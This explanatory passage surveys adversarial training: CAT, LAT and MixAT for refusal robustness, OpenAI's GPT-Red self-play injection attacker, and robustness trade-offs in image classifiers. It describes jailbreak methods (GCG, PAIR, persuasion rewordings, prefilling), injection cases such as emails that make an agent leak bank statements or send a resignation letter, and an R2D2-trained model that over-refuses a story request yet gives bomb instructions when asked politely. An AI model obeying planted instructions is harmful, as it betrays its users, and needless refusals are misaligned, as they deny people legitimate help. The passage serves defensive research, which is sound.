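Each CAT attack takes ten forward and ten backward passes through the model. R2D2's five search steps take 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes, because GCG has to test so many candidate strings. In Xhonneux's timings on one A100, a full weight update took 3.2 seconds with CAT and 1,568 seconds with R2D2. The R2D2 batch was four times as large, so R2D2 took about 120 times as long per example.

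Xhonneux found that robustness to embedding attacks went together with robustness to text attacks, even though the altered embeddings generally match no real tokens and no user could type them. Across a handful of Gemma models, the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG had a correlation of 0.99. Fine-tuning on the same data without any attack gave no extra robustness, so the gain came from the inner loop. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* offers a partial explanation. For a simplified kind of transformer, it derives an upper bound on the error under text attacks, and this bound falls as the embedding changes used in training get larger.

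Xhonneux also tried training with a single-step attack, which can make image classifiers collapse. The resulting model was about as robust as with ten steps, but slightly less useful.

CAT is weakest against reworded requests. A paraphrase uses different words, and often a different number of them, so its embeddings may lie far from those of the original request. PAIR still succeeded often against two of the five models that Xhonneux trained, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. Hu and colleagues note that past-tense rewrites and translations can also get past such training, so they generate more varied prompts.

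### Changing the hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks further inside the model, by changing the hidden activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Sheshadri and colleagues reasoned that later layers represent ideas more abstractly, so an attack there might reach a harmful ability that ordinary fine-tuning only hides. They say their results support this idea but don't confirm it.

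Their attack changes the activations at four layers spread through the network, with a separate limit on the size of the change at each layer. It changes them only at the token positions of the request. As in CAT, gradient steps adjust the changes to make the harmful answer more likely, and the model then learns to refuse while the changes are applied. An earlier form of LAT pushed the model away from good behaviour without targeting a particular bad answer. That form did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

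On Llama 3 8B, Sheshadri and colleagues compared ordinary refusal training with a version that added both embedding and latent attacks. With the attacks added, PAIR's success rate was 3.3% instead of 14.3%, and GCG's was 0.9% instead of 3.9%. Prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, fell proportionally less, from 13.5% to 6.8%, and was the most successful attack against the second version. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 2.6 points lower with the attacks added.

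With the added attacks, training took about nine times as much compute as refusal training, but far less than R2D2. LAT is hard to set up, though. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the choice of data, layers and limits on attack size mattered, and that training was unstable without ordinary examples mixed in. They tested only models with fewer than 10 billion weights. The trained model still answered a harmful question presented as curiosity about history.

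### Combining several attacks

*MixAT* addresses the paraphrase problem by combining rewording with the embedding attack. A language model first rewords the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, a technique called PAP. The inner loop then runs the embedding attack on the reworded request, so it searches around text that is already adversarial. By default, half of the batches use reworded requests and half use the originals. Training on too many reworded requests can make the model worse at refusing plain ones.

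The experiments in *MixAT* compare the main methods on Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model. The last three columns give attack success rates, and the final one counts a request as broken if any of the attacks tried got a harmful answer:

| Training method | What the attack changes | Estimated training cost | GCG | PAP | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 85% | 87.5% | 100% |
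| R2D2 | Added tokens | $192 | 0% | 65% | 77.5% |
| CAT | Embeddings | $20 | 12.5% | 25% | 67.5% |
| LAT | Hidden activations | $8 | 20% | 30% | 52.5% |
| PAP only | Wording | $9 | 55% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| MixAT | Wording and embeddings | $11 | 12.5% | 0% | 12.5–15% |
| MixAT with some GCG | Wording, embeddings and added tokens | $80 | 2.5% | 0% | 7.5% |

R2D2 stops GCG completely but fails against most PAP rewordings, while training on PAP alone has the opposite result. The rates come from 40 harmful requests, so one request accounts for 2.5 percentage points and small differences mean little. The row for LAT may also understate how well it works, because *MixAT* reports trouble tuning it on this model. On Llama 3 8B, the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues released did better, with at least one attack succeeding on 40% of requests, compared with 25% for MixAT and 82.5% for CAT.

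Robustness depends on how the attacks are combined. Alternating between reworded requests and embedding attacks, without applying one on top of the other, left 22.5% of requests vulnerable on Zephyr. The attacks also need to be updated as the model trains. When MixAT generated all of its attacks in advance against the original Llama 3 8B, the share of vulnerable requests rose from 25% to 52.5%. MixAT's main remaining weakness is GCG. Adding GCG strings to a tenth of the training mix largely fixes this, but makes training cost about eight times as much.

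MixAT trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model's original ones. A developer can scale the adapter's effect up or down without further training. On Zephyr, setting the adapter between half and full strength kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness, but higher settings made the model refuse too often.

Combining attacks can also help models that score text instead of writing it. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained search models and reward models (which rate a chat model's answers) against typing errors, token swaps, embedding changes and inserted text. Training on the combination could make them more robust than training on a single attack, even against that attack. Training on token swaps or embedding changes gave little protection against inserted text, which matters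 for prompt injection. Failure is also easier to judge in scoring models, since an irrelevant passage should never outrank a relevant one.

### The outer loss

Whatever the inner loop changes, the outer loop has to lower the probability of the harmful answer, raise that of the refusal and leave ordinary behaviour alone. Hu and colleagues use a loss with one term for each:

$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\,\log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}}\;+\;\lambda\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x')\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)\Big]}_{\text{retain}}$$

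*x* + δ is the attacked request, and *p* with the subscript θ is the probability the current model assigns to an answer. The away term falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely, and the toward term falls as the refusal becomes more likely. The retain term uses ordinary requests *x′* from the retain set, with no attack. It measures how far the model's replies have moved from those of a frozen copy, θ₀, made before adversarial training. λ sets the weight of the retain term.

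Suppose a model under attack gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.20 and the refusal 0.05. The away and toward terms add up to ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39. After training, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.60, and the sum is ln(0.01/0.60) = −4.09. A real answer has many tokens, so its total probability is usually much smaller, but the calculation is the same.

The away and toward terms use only harmful examples that end in a refusal, so a model can satisfy both by refusing everything, without learning to recognise harm. The retain term penalises refusing harmless requests. Suppose there are only two possible replies to an ordinary request, and the original model helped 99% of the time and refused 1% of the time. If the trained model keeps these rates, the retain term is zero and the total loss stays at −4.09. If it now refuses 90% of the time, the divergence is 2.22, and with λ = 1 the total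 rises to −1.87. Without the retain term, the loss would be −4.09 in both cases.

A complete update using embedding changes looks like this:

```
for each batch of harmful requests x, with answers harm and safe:

    # inner loop: attack the current model
    delta = 0 for every token in x
    repeat 10 times:
        g     = gradient of log p(harm | emb(x) + delta)
                with respect to delta
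        delta = delta + step * sign(g)
        scale delta back wherever it exceeds the limit

    # outer loop: refuse the attack, keep ordinary behaviour
    away    =  log p(harm | emb(x) + delta)
    toward  = -log p(safe | emb(x) + delta)
    retain  = KL(original model, current model) on ordinary requests
    loss    = away + toward + lambda * retain
    weights = weights - learning_rate * gradient of loss
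              with respect to weights
```

A retain set protects only the kinds of request it represents. R2D2's retain set consisted of ordinary conversations, yet Xhonneux found that the resulting model refused "Tell me a story". When the user asked politely, the model told the story, but it also gave bomb-making instructions. The harmful requests in the training data were mostly blunt commands, so the model had apparently learned to refuse that style of request.

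Researchers disagree about the details of the loss. The away term above has no lower limit, so cutting the harmful answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the loss by another 4.6 with little practical benefit. Xhonneux added cut-offs to prevent this, but Hu and colleagues removed them and found that robustness improved. Mazeika and colleagues instead used −log(1 − *p*), which falls from 0.22 to 0.01 in the example and can't go below zero. Xhonneux could not make a model both robust and useful with this version, but Sheshadri and colleagues used it successfully. The best choice probably depends on the other settings.

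The retain term also has two forms. R2D2 and CAT train the model on example replies from the retain set. Sheshadri and colleagues got generally better results on Llama 3 by keeping the model close to its original replies, as in the formula above. They suspect this helps when the example replies are worse than what the model would have written.

Xhonneux's other method, CAPO, needs no retain set. It trains the model to prefer the refusal over the harmful answer more strongly than the original model does, by a fixed margin rather than by as much as possible. A Phi-3-mini model trained this way resisted the GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN attacks on all 40 test requests.

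### Training agents against prompt injection

AI companies now also train agents, which are models that browse the web, read email and use other software. Agents face a further threat called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of an email that tricks an agent into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker. The agent should ignore the planted instructions and finish the task rather than simply refuse, because the user's own request was harmless.

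The attack has to steer the agent through a long series of separate actions, and there is no smooth quantity to optimize. OpenAI therefore uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different approaches and training strengthens those that earn a reward.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes how the company adversarially trains its browser agent. OpenAI trained a language model to act as an attacker and write prompt injections. The attacker sends a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft, several times if necessary. Outside attackers can't see this reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find weaknesses before they do.

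In one attack found this way, a malicious email made the agent send the user's boss a resignation letter instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacks it finds, giving priority to those that still work, and had already released one such version to all Atlas users. It published no failure rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

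### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger attacker, GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain that fixed collections of attacks are too small, so models learn to resist the patterns in them and stay vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. They used self-play, in which the attacker and the defending models train against each other. One round goes as follows:

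1. The training program picks a task, a defender and a place where a real attacker might plant text, such as a search result or a downloaded file.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as making the defender leak private data, and some limited information, such as the user's latest message.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises it.
4. Automatic checks reject the final attack if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns no reward.
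5. The defender carries out the task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and completing the task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The reward for completing the task serves a similar purpose to the retain term, since a defender that refused everything would lose that reward. GPT-Red also trains against many defenders, so that it learns to look for each model's weaknesses instead of exploiting the quirks of one. As the defenders improve, it has to find new attacks.

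Under the threat model, GPT-Red can change one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files. It can query the defender only a limited number of times and can't see the defender's weights. But it sometimes sees the defender's full record of the task and its token probabilities, which would help a real attacker a great deal. OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run for a language model.

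OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares the model GPT-Red with human red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Both attacked GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, which differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of them and the humans in 13%. GPT-Red's training doesn't explain the whole gap. In a similar test by Wallace and colleagues, GPT-5.5, which had no such training, roughly matched the humans with a single attempt and beat them when it could query the defender and revise its attacks.

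After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to write injections for training GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message. Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning had succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol had a sixth as many failures as the company's best model of four months earlier, which The Hacker News (2026) identifies as GPT-5.5. OpenAI also tested general abilities and over-refusal, and reports that normal capabilities were unaffected.

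The 0.05% is the least useful of these figures for predicting how the model will do against other attackers, because GPT-Red also supplied the training attacks. The sixfold drop doesn't measure the effect of adversarial training alone, because OpenAI had already used weaker versions of GPT-Red to train its earlier models, and successive models differ in many other ways.

### Newer models and Anthropic's results

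OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT‑5.6 Sol" and credits new training techniques for its greater resistance to jailbreaks. The overview doesn't describe these techniques or give figures for either improvement.

Anthropic uses reinforcement learning too, planting injections in simulated web pages and rewarding its Claude models for recognising them and refusing to comply. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, compared with 13.8% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate for Opus 4.5 fell to 1.4% with Anthropic's improved safeguards, which include separate classifiers that scan incoming content for injections.

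When Anthropic published these figures, it said that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. OpenAI's later result with GPT-Red suggests the opposite, at least when measured by the number of scenarios broken. However, the two companies were judging different systems, and attacks can succeed often without being very creative.

Anthropic's figures have since improved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Training alone may not explain the browser result, because it comes from Anthropic's own software, where other safeguards may also have stopped attacks.

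## What adversarial training costs in accuracy, computing and refusals

### How much clean accuracy it costs

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not what an ordinary network would have scored. A reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% can't tell whether making the model robust lowered its accuracy by two points or ten. Bunzel published VanillaBench in July 2026 to provide this comparison. It tests the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, in four test settings, against several baselines. These include the best and the median ordinary model on the Papers with Code leaderboards, and an ordinary network with the same architecture as the robust one.

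The last three columns show how far the robust models fall short on average, in percentage points. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Test setting | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Below the best ordinary model | Below the median ordinary model | Below the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 at 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
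| ImageNet, ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 |

The right baseline depends on the question. The larger gaps matter to a company choosing a classifier, because it gives up the best ordinary one it could have used. A researcher isolating the effect of adversarial training should compare networks with the same architecture, but for 94 of VanillaBench's 184 matched models, Bunzel found no published ordinary result for the exact architecture and used a related one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap falls from 17.5 to 14.0 points. The ImageNet gap stays at 8.5 because every match there was exact.

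A substitute baseline can also hide a loss of accuracy. The most robust model in the ℓ2 setting scores 0.17 points above its baseline, but that baseline is a much smaller network.

The CIFAR-10 model with the highest reported robust accuracy under ℓ∞, 75.28%, has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, which is 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. The reported robust accuracy was too high, and RobustBench now gives 73.10%, measured with a stronger attack. The model was built from a network by Bartoldson and colleagues that scores slightly higher on both measures, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

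VanillaBench includes no models from after 2024, and the RobustBench leaderboard is missing at least one better result than that of the Bartoldson network, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists as first. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on CIFAR-10 and millions of generated pictures. It reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy, which narrows the clean-accuracy gap to the best ordinary model to 3.7 points. On CIFAR-100, their transformer reached 44.07% robust accuracy and 82.45% clean accuracy, the latter still 13.6 points below the best ordinary model.

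### A problem where the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its negative otherwise. There are also many weak features, each equal to the label times a small number η, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

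Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. A single weak feature predicts the right label only 51% of the time, but their average is right 99.9% of the time because most of the noise cancels out. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on the weak features. When the label is +1, an attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06 moves their average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier is then almost always wrong. The same shift barely affects the strong feature, whose value is 1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

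Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit for every possible classifier on this problem:

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ e\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *e* is the classifier's error rate on clean inputs and *p* is how often the strong feature matches the label. With *p* = 0.95, the fraction is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy at most 76%.

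The limit arises because some attacked inputs look exactly like clean inputs with the opposite label. For example, an input might have a strong feature of +1 and weak features that average −0.03. Without an attack, it comes from the 5% of cases in which the strong feature is wrong, so the label is −1. Under attack, it comes from the 95% in which the strong feature is right, so the label is +1. Any answer that is right for one version is wrong for the other. The attacked version is 19 times as common, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

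The proof applies when the ℓ∞ attack has size at least 2η, which is enough to reverse the weak features, and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. Under these conditions, the trade-off remains even with unlimited training data.

### Whether real images are like this

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that standard image datasets don't meet these conditions. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between each picture and the nearest picture of another class. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the smallest distance was 0.212, or about 54 of the 255 colour levels. An attacker limited to 8 levels can't get halfway to a picture of another class. The classes in three other datasets were also far enough apart, except for a few duplicate or very noisy pictures.

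When classes are at least 2*r* apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly robust to attacks of size *r*. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible picture. An attack of size *r* leaves the input within *r* of its own class and at least *r* away from every other, so the answer doesn't change.

Building this classifier would require knowing every picture that could belong to each class, but Yang and colleagues could measure only finite datasets. They acknowledge that their result doesn't guarantee perfect accuracy on new pictures. Separation is also easy to satisfy, since almost any two unrelated photographs differ greatly in at least one pixel. A permitted attack sometimes changes what a small picture shows, so a classifier that always kept the original label would sometimes disagree with human judgement.

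Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, a network may fail to learn it from the available data. Yang and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD classified 93% of attacked training pictures correctly, but only 44% of attacked test pictures. They also tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, this raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. So some of the apparent trade-off on SVHN came from a failure to generalise.

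*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) shows that a perfect robust classifier can exist even when no training method can learn it from a limited training set. In the paper's example, the label depends on a long row of coin flips through an arbitrary rule, and one extra feature with a tiny value also reveals the label. An ordinary classifier reads the extra feature and is always right. An attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule itself. With 22 coin flips there are about 4.2 million combinations. A training set of 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's, covers at most 1.2% of them, and the classifier can only guess on the rest, so no training method can average even 51% robust accuracy.

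Prach and Lampert found a milder version of this extreme case in CIFAR-10. Some directions in the data vary so little that a robust classifier can't use them, yet an ordinary classifier trained on those directions alone does well. They conclude that the amount of training data is the main factor in robust performance. Their experiments support the explanation but don't directly measure the accuracy lost to PGD training, because they use networks with guaranteed robustness to small ℓ2 changes.

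### How adding correct examples can increase error

Training on correctly labelled attacked pictures can make a network less accurate on clean ones. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show how this happens in linear regression, even when the true rule is perfectly accurate and robust.

Suppose the correct output is the first input plus the third, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The learner chooses the weights with the smallest ℓ2 norm that fit its data. From the single example (0, 0, 1), whose correct output is 1, it learns (0, 0, 1), so only its first weight is wrong. When the example (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1, is added, it learns (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong.

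If the second input varies much more than the first in real data, the new error outweighs the improvement. With variances of 1 for the first input and 10 for the second, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. More examples would determine all three weights and remove the problem.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the clean-accuracy gap between ordinary and PGD training did shrink as the training set grew. They also tried robust self-training, in which an ordinary classifier labels extra pictures and a second network trains adversarially on those and the original data. With 500,000 extra pictures, the results were as follows:

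| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra pictures | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD, with extra pictures | 91.8% | 58.5% |

With the extra pictures available to both networks, the gap in accuracy between robust and ordinary training falls from 7.9 points to 4.6, a reduction of a little under half. Comparing the robust network trained with the extra pictures to an ordinary network trained without them gives a smaller gap of 3.4 points, but this ignores the improvement that ordinary training also gets from the extra data.

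Wu, Song and colleagues saw a much larger effect with transformers. When trained on only the original CIFAR-10 pictures, their smaller network had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When generated pictures made up 90% of the training mix, these figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. Transformers overfit small datasets badly, so these results probably overstate the benefit for other networks.

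Tsipras and colleagues had found an apparently opposite pattern. With very little data, especially on handwritten digits, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, and it reduced it only as they added more data. The two findings may describe different parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that, in a simple model with small attacks, the accuracy gap between standard and adversarial training first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing. With larger attacks that can change the correct answer, the gap remains even with unlimited data.

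The training method also accounts for some of the lost accuracy. *Robust Alignment*, by Wang and colleagues, showed this by weakening the attack on borderline pictures. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains one copy of a network on clean pictures and another on attacked ones, then combines their weights at intervals. It reports a much better balance between accuracy on clean and attacked pictures than with a single copy. The effect on accuracy also depends on the kind of attack. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network against small rotations and shifts, its accuracy on clean pictures rose from 94.6% to 95.0%.

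The loss of accuracy on images looks more like a problem of data and training than a mathematical necessity, at least for small attacks. But the existence proofs don't show how to train a network without losing accuracy, and the remaining gap on CIFAR-100 is large.

### The computing cost

Ten-step PGD training needs eleven forward and backward passes per update, but developers often use fewer steps on large images. The four ImageNet models examined in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with three-step PGD, which needs four passes.

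"Free" adversarial training avoids separate passes for the attack by using one backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the image, then updating the weights and the attack together. It repeats each batch several times to let the attack build up, and goes through the dataset proportionally fewer times. With eight repeats and an eighth as many epochs, the total computation is about the same as in ordinary training. However, each attack step uses a gradient from before the latest weight update, so the attack is always slightly out of date.

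"Fast" adversarial training uses FGSM from a random start, with one pass to compute the attack and one to update the weights. Its main risk is catastrophic overfitting, which also occurs in training against attacks that change only a few pixels. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports that basic one-step training against such attacks left three networks with robust accuracies of 0.0%, 0.1% and 0.8%. A version that smooths the loss reached 58.9% to 78.6% on the same networks.

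Free and FGSM adversarial training can produce less accurate models even when training doesn't collapse. *EasyRobust* (2025), which describes a toolkit for training robust image models, compares several versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The toolkit's own adversarially trained version was more accurate than the free version by 5.14 percentage points on clean images and 6.32 points under AutoAttack. It was more accurate than the FGSM version by 9.48 and 8.66 points, respectively. Other differences between the training recipes may explain part of these gaps.

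Counting passes per update also doesn't account for the extra computing needed for larger networks and longer training, which have produced much of the recent progress. Wu, Song and colleagues first trained a smaller transformer for 2,000 epochs and got 94.35% clean and 71.31% robust accuracy. Their best result came from a larger transformer trained for 10,000 epochs, which gained 1.4 points of clean accuracy and 3.7 points of robust accuracy. It ran at about a third of the speed, so training took roughly 16 times as long on the same hardware.

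### What language models lose

Adversarial training can make a language model lose some of its abilities or refuse harmless requests, and these effects need separate tests. Sheshadri and colleagues found a loss of ability in Llama 3 8B, whose MMLU score dropped by 2.6 points. But MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, so a model could do well on it and still refuse to tell a story, as the R2D2 model did. To measure over-refusal, testers give the model harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous, and count how many it refuses.

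Even a small rise in over-refusal can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a chat model receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. Training that lowers the attack success rate from 10% to 1% prevents 90 harmful answers. If it also raises the over-refusal rate by one percentage point, the model refuses almost 10,000 more harmless requests. That may be worth it if the harmful answers are dangerous enough, but we can't judge this from the attack success rate alone. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, which encounter far more normal street signs than altered ones.

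OpenAI reported no loss of normal capabilities after training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. But its announcement gives no capability scores or over-refusal rates, so readers can't tell whether the tests would have detected a loss as small as Llama 3's.

The computing cost of adversarial training varies widely. Each method that *MixAT* compared on a small chat model cost under $200, while GPT-Red took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases, and its cost comes on top of training the model it protects. OpenAI can spread that cost by using the same attacker to write training attacks for several models.

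*Scaling Trends* (2024) studied language models across a thousandfold range of sizes and found that larger ones need fewer adversarial examples to become robust but more computing power overall. Their robustness also often carries over better to new kinds of attack. Using more computing power for an attack steadily raised its success rate, even against adversarially trained models.

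## Attacks that adversarial training does not cover

An attacker can get around adversarial training by changing an input in a way that was not used in training, by choosing an input unlike those in the training data or, if the model writes text, by supplying the first words of its answer. Researchers have proposed remedies for all of these weaknesses, but none is complete.

### Other kinds of change to a picture

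A network that resists one kind of change may have little resistance to another. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks against two kinds. The ℓ∞ attack can change every colour value slightly, by up to 4/255. The ℓ1 attack can make changes that add up to at most 2000/255, which is enough to move nearly eight of a picture's 3,072 values across their whole range.

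| Trained against | Clean accuracy | Under ℓ∞ | Under ℓ1 | Under the worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

For the last row, Tramèr and Boneh ran both attacks on each training picture and used whichever gave the higher loss. The network resists both attacks, but its accuracy against each is a few points lower than that of the network trained for that attack alone. The method also takes more computation as the number of attacks grows. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) cautioned that the reported accuracies might fall if the attacks restarted from several random points. Tramèr and Boneh report 20 restarts on CIFAR-10, so the caution probably concerns an earlier version of their tests.

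Attackers can also combine two kinds of change. A network trained against both ℓ∞ changes and small rotations and shifts kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one kind. When the attacker combined a weaker ℓ∞ change with a smaller rotation, accuracy fell to 56.0%.

Tramèr and Boneh showed that some of this trade-off can be unavoidable, using the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, in which an ℓ∞ attack can reverse thousands of weak features but barely changes the one strong feature. An ℓ1 attack with a limit of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but spread over 10,000 weak features it would change each by only 0.0002. An input whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1 could therefore be a +1 input after the ℓ∞ attack or a −1 input after the ℓ1 attack. A classifier can't tell the two apart, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for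 the other, so its accuracies under the two attacks can't average more than 50%, which is what it would get by always answering +1.

Real pictures are evidently kinder than this, since the network trained against both attacks scored over 60% on each.

Adversarial training on handwritten digits led to a different problem, gradient masking. A network trained against ℓ∞ changes seemed to keep 78.1% accuracy under an ℓ2 version of PGD, but an attack that used no gradients cut it to 14.0%. Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the network's first layer, which had learned to ignore pixel values below 0.3. Most pixels in these pictures are zero, so a slight change to one of them doesn't affect the loss, and its gradient is zero. The gradient therefore gives PGD no information about which of these pixels to change, although raising a few of them past 0.3 would fool the network. Networks trained against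 ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together also learned to ignore low pixel values, and the best of them kept only 52.4% accuracy under the worst of the three attacks.

### Fog, snow and other unforeseen attacks

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) presents attacks that look nothing like the usual faint patterns. Fog and Snow draw fog or snow over the picture, Gabor covers it with a striped texture, and JPEG alters the numbers in the compressed file. Elastic, adapted from earlier work, warps the picture. All five use gradients to find the most harmful version. The adversarial snow fools networks more often than heavier random snow does.

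Kang and colleagues tested these five attacks and an ℓ1 attack at six sizes each, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They scored each network relative to networks trained directly against the same attack, which would themselves score about 100. The last column averages the scores for the six attacks.

| Trained against | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Unforeseen-attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
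| ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞ at 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞ at 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, best setting | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Moderate ℓ∞ training triples the score against unforeseen attacks. Increasing the training perturbation beyond 4/255 lowers that score, while the ℓ∞ score keeps rising up to 16/255. A developer who measures only ℓ∞ robustness would therefore choose a network that is weaker against unforeseen attacks. Training against ℓ2 perturbations protects better against unforeseen attacks, but its best score is only about half of what training directly on those attacks would achieve.

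The size of the test attack matters as well. One ℓ2-trained network seemed to resist small warps but failed against large ones, a difference that a test at a single size would have missed. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same group, found that training against strong warping improved accuracy under strong warping but reduced it under every other kind of attack tested.

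### Learning a new attack can weaken old defences

Training a network on each new attack as it appears can reduce its resistance to earlier ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, Wang, Wang and Qian (2025) trained a network on three attacks in sequence on CIFAR-10, and its resistance to the earlier attacks gradually weakened. This happens because the network uses the same weights against every attack, and nothing in the new training preserves its resistance to the old ones.

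Wang and colleagues respond by keeping some of the defences separate. They freeze a large pretrained network, then add small trainable modules and, for each attack, a router that selects which modules to use. Another network predicts which router suits each incoming picture. After a sequence of seven attacks on ImageNet, accuracy was between 60.7% and 64.1% depending on the attack, compared with 54.8% to 57.7% for the best earlier method. An attacker who knows the design could also target the choice of router, so these figures may not hold against attacks built for this system.

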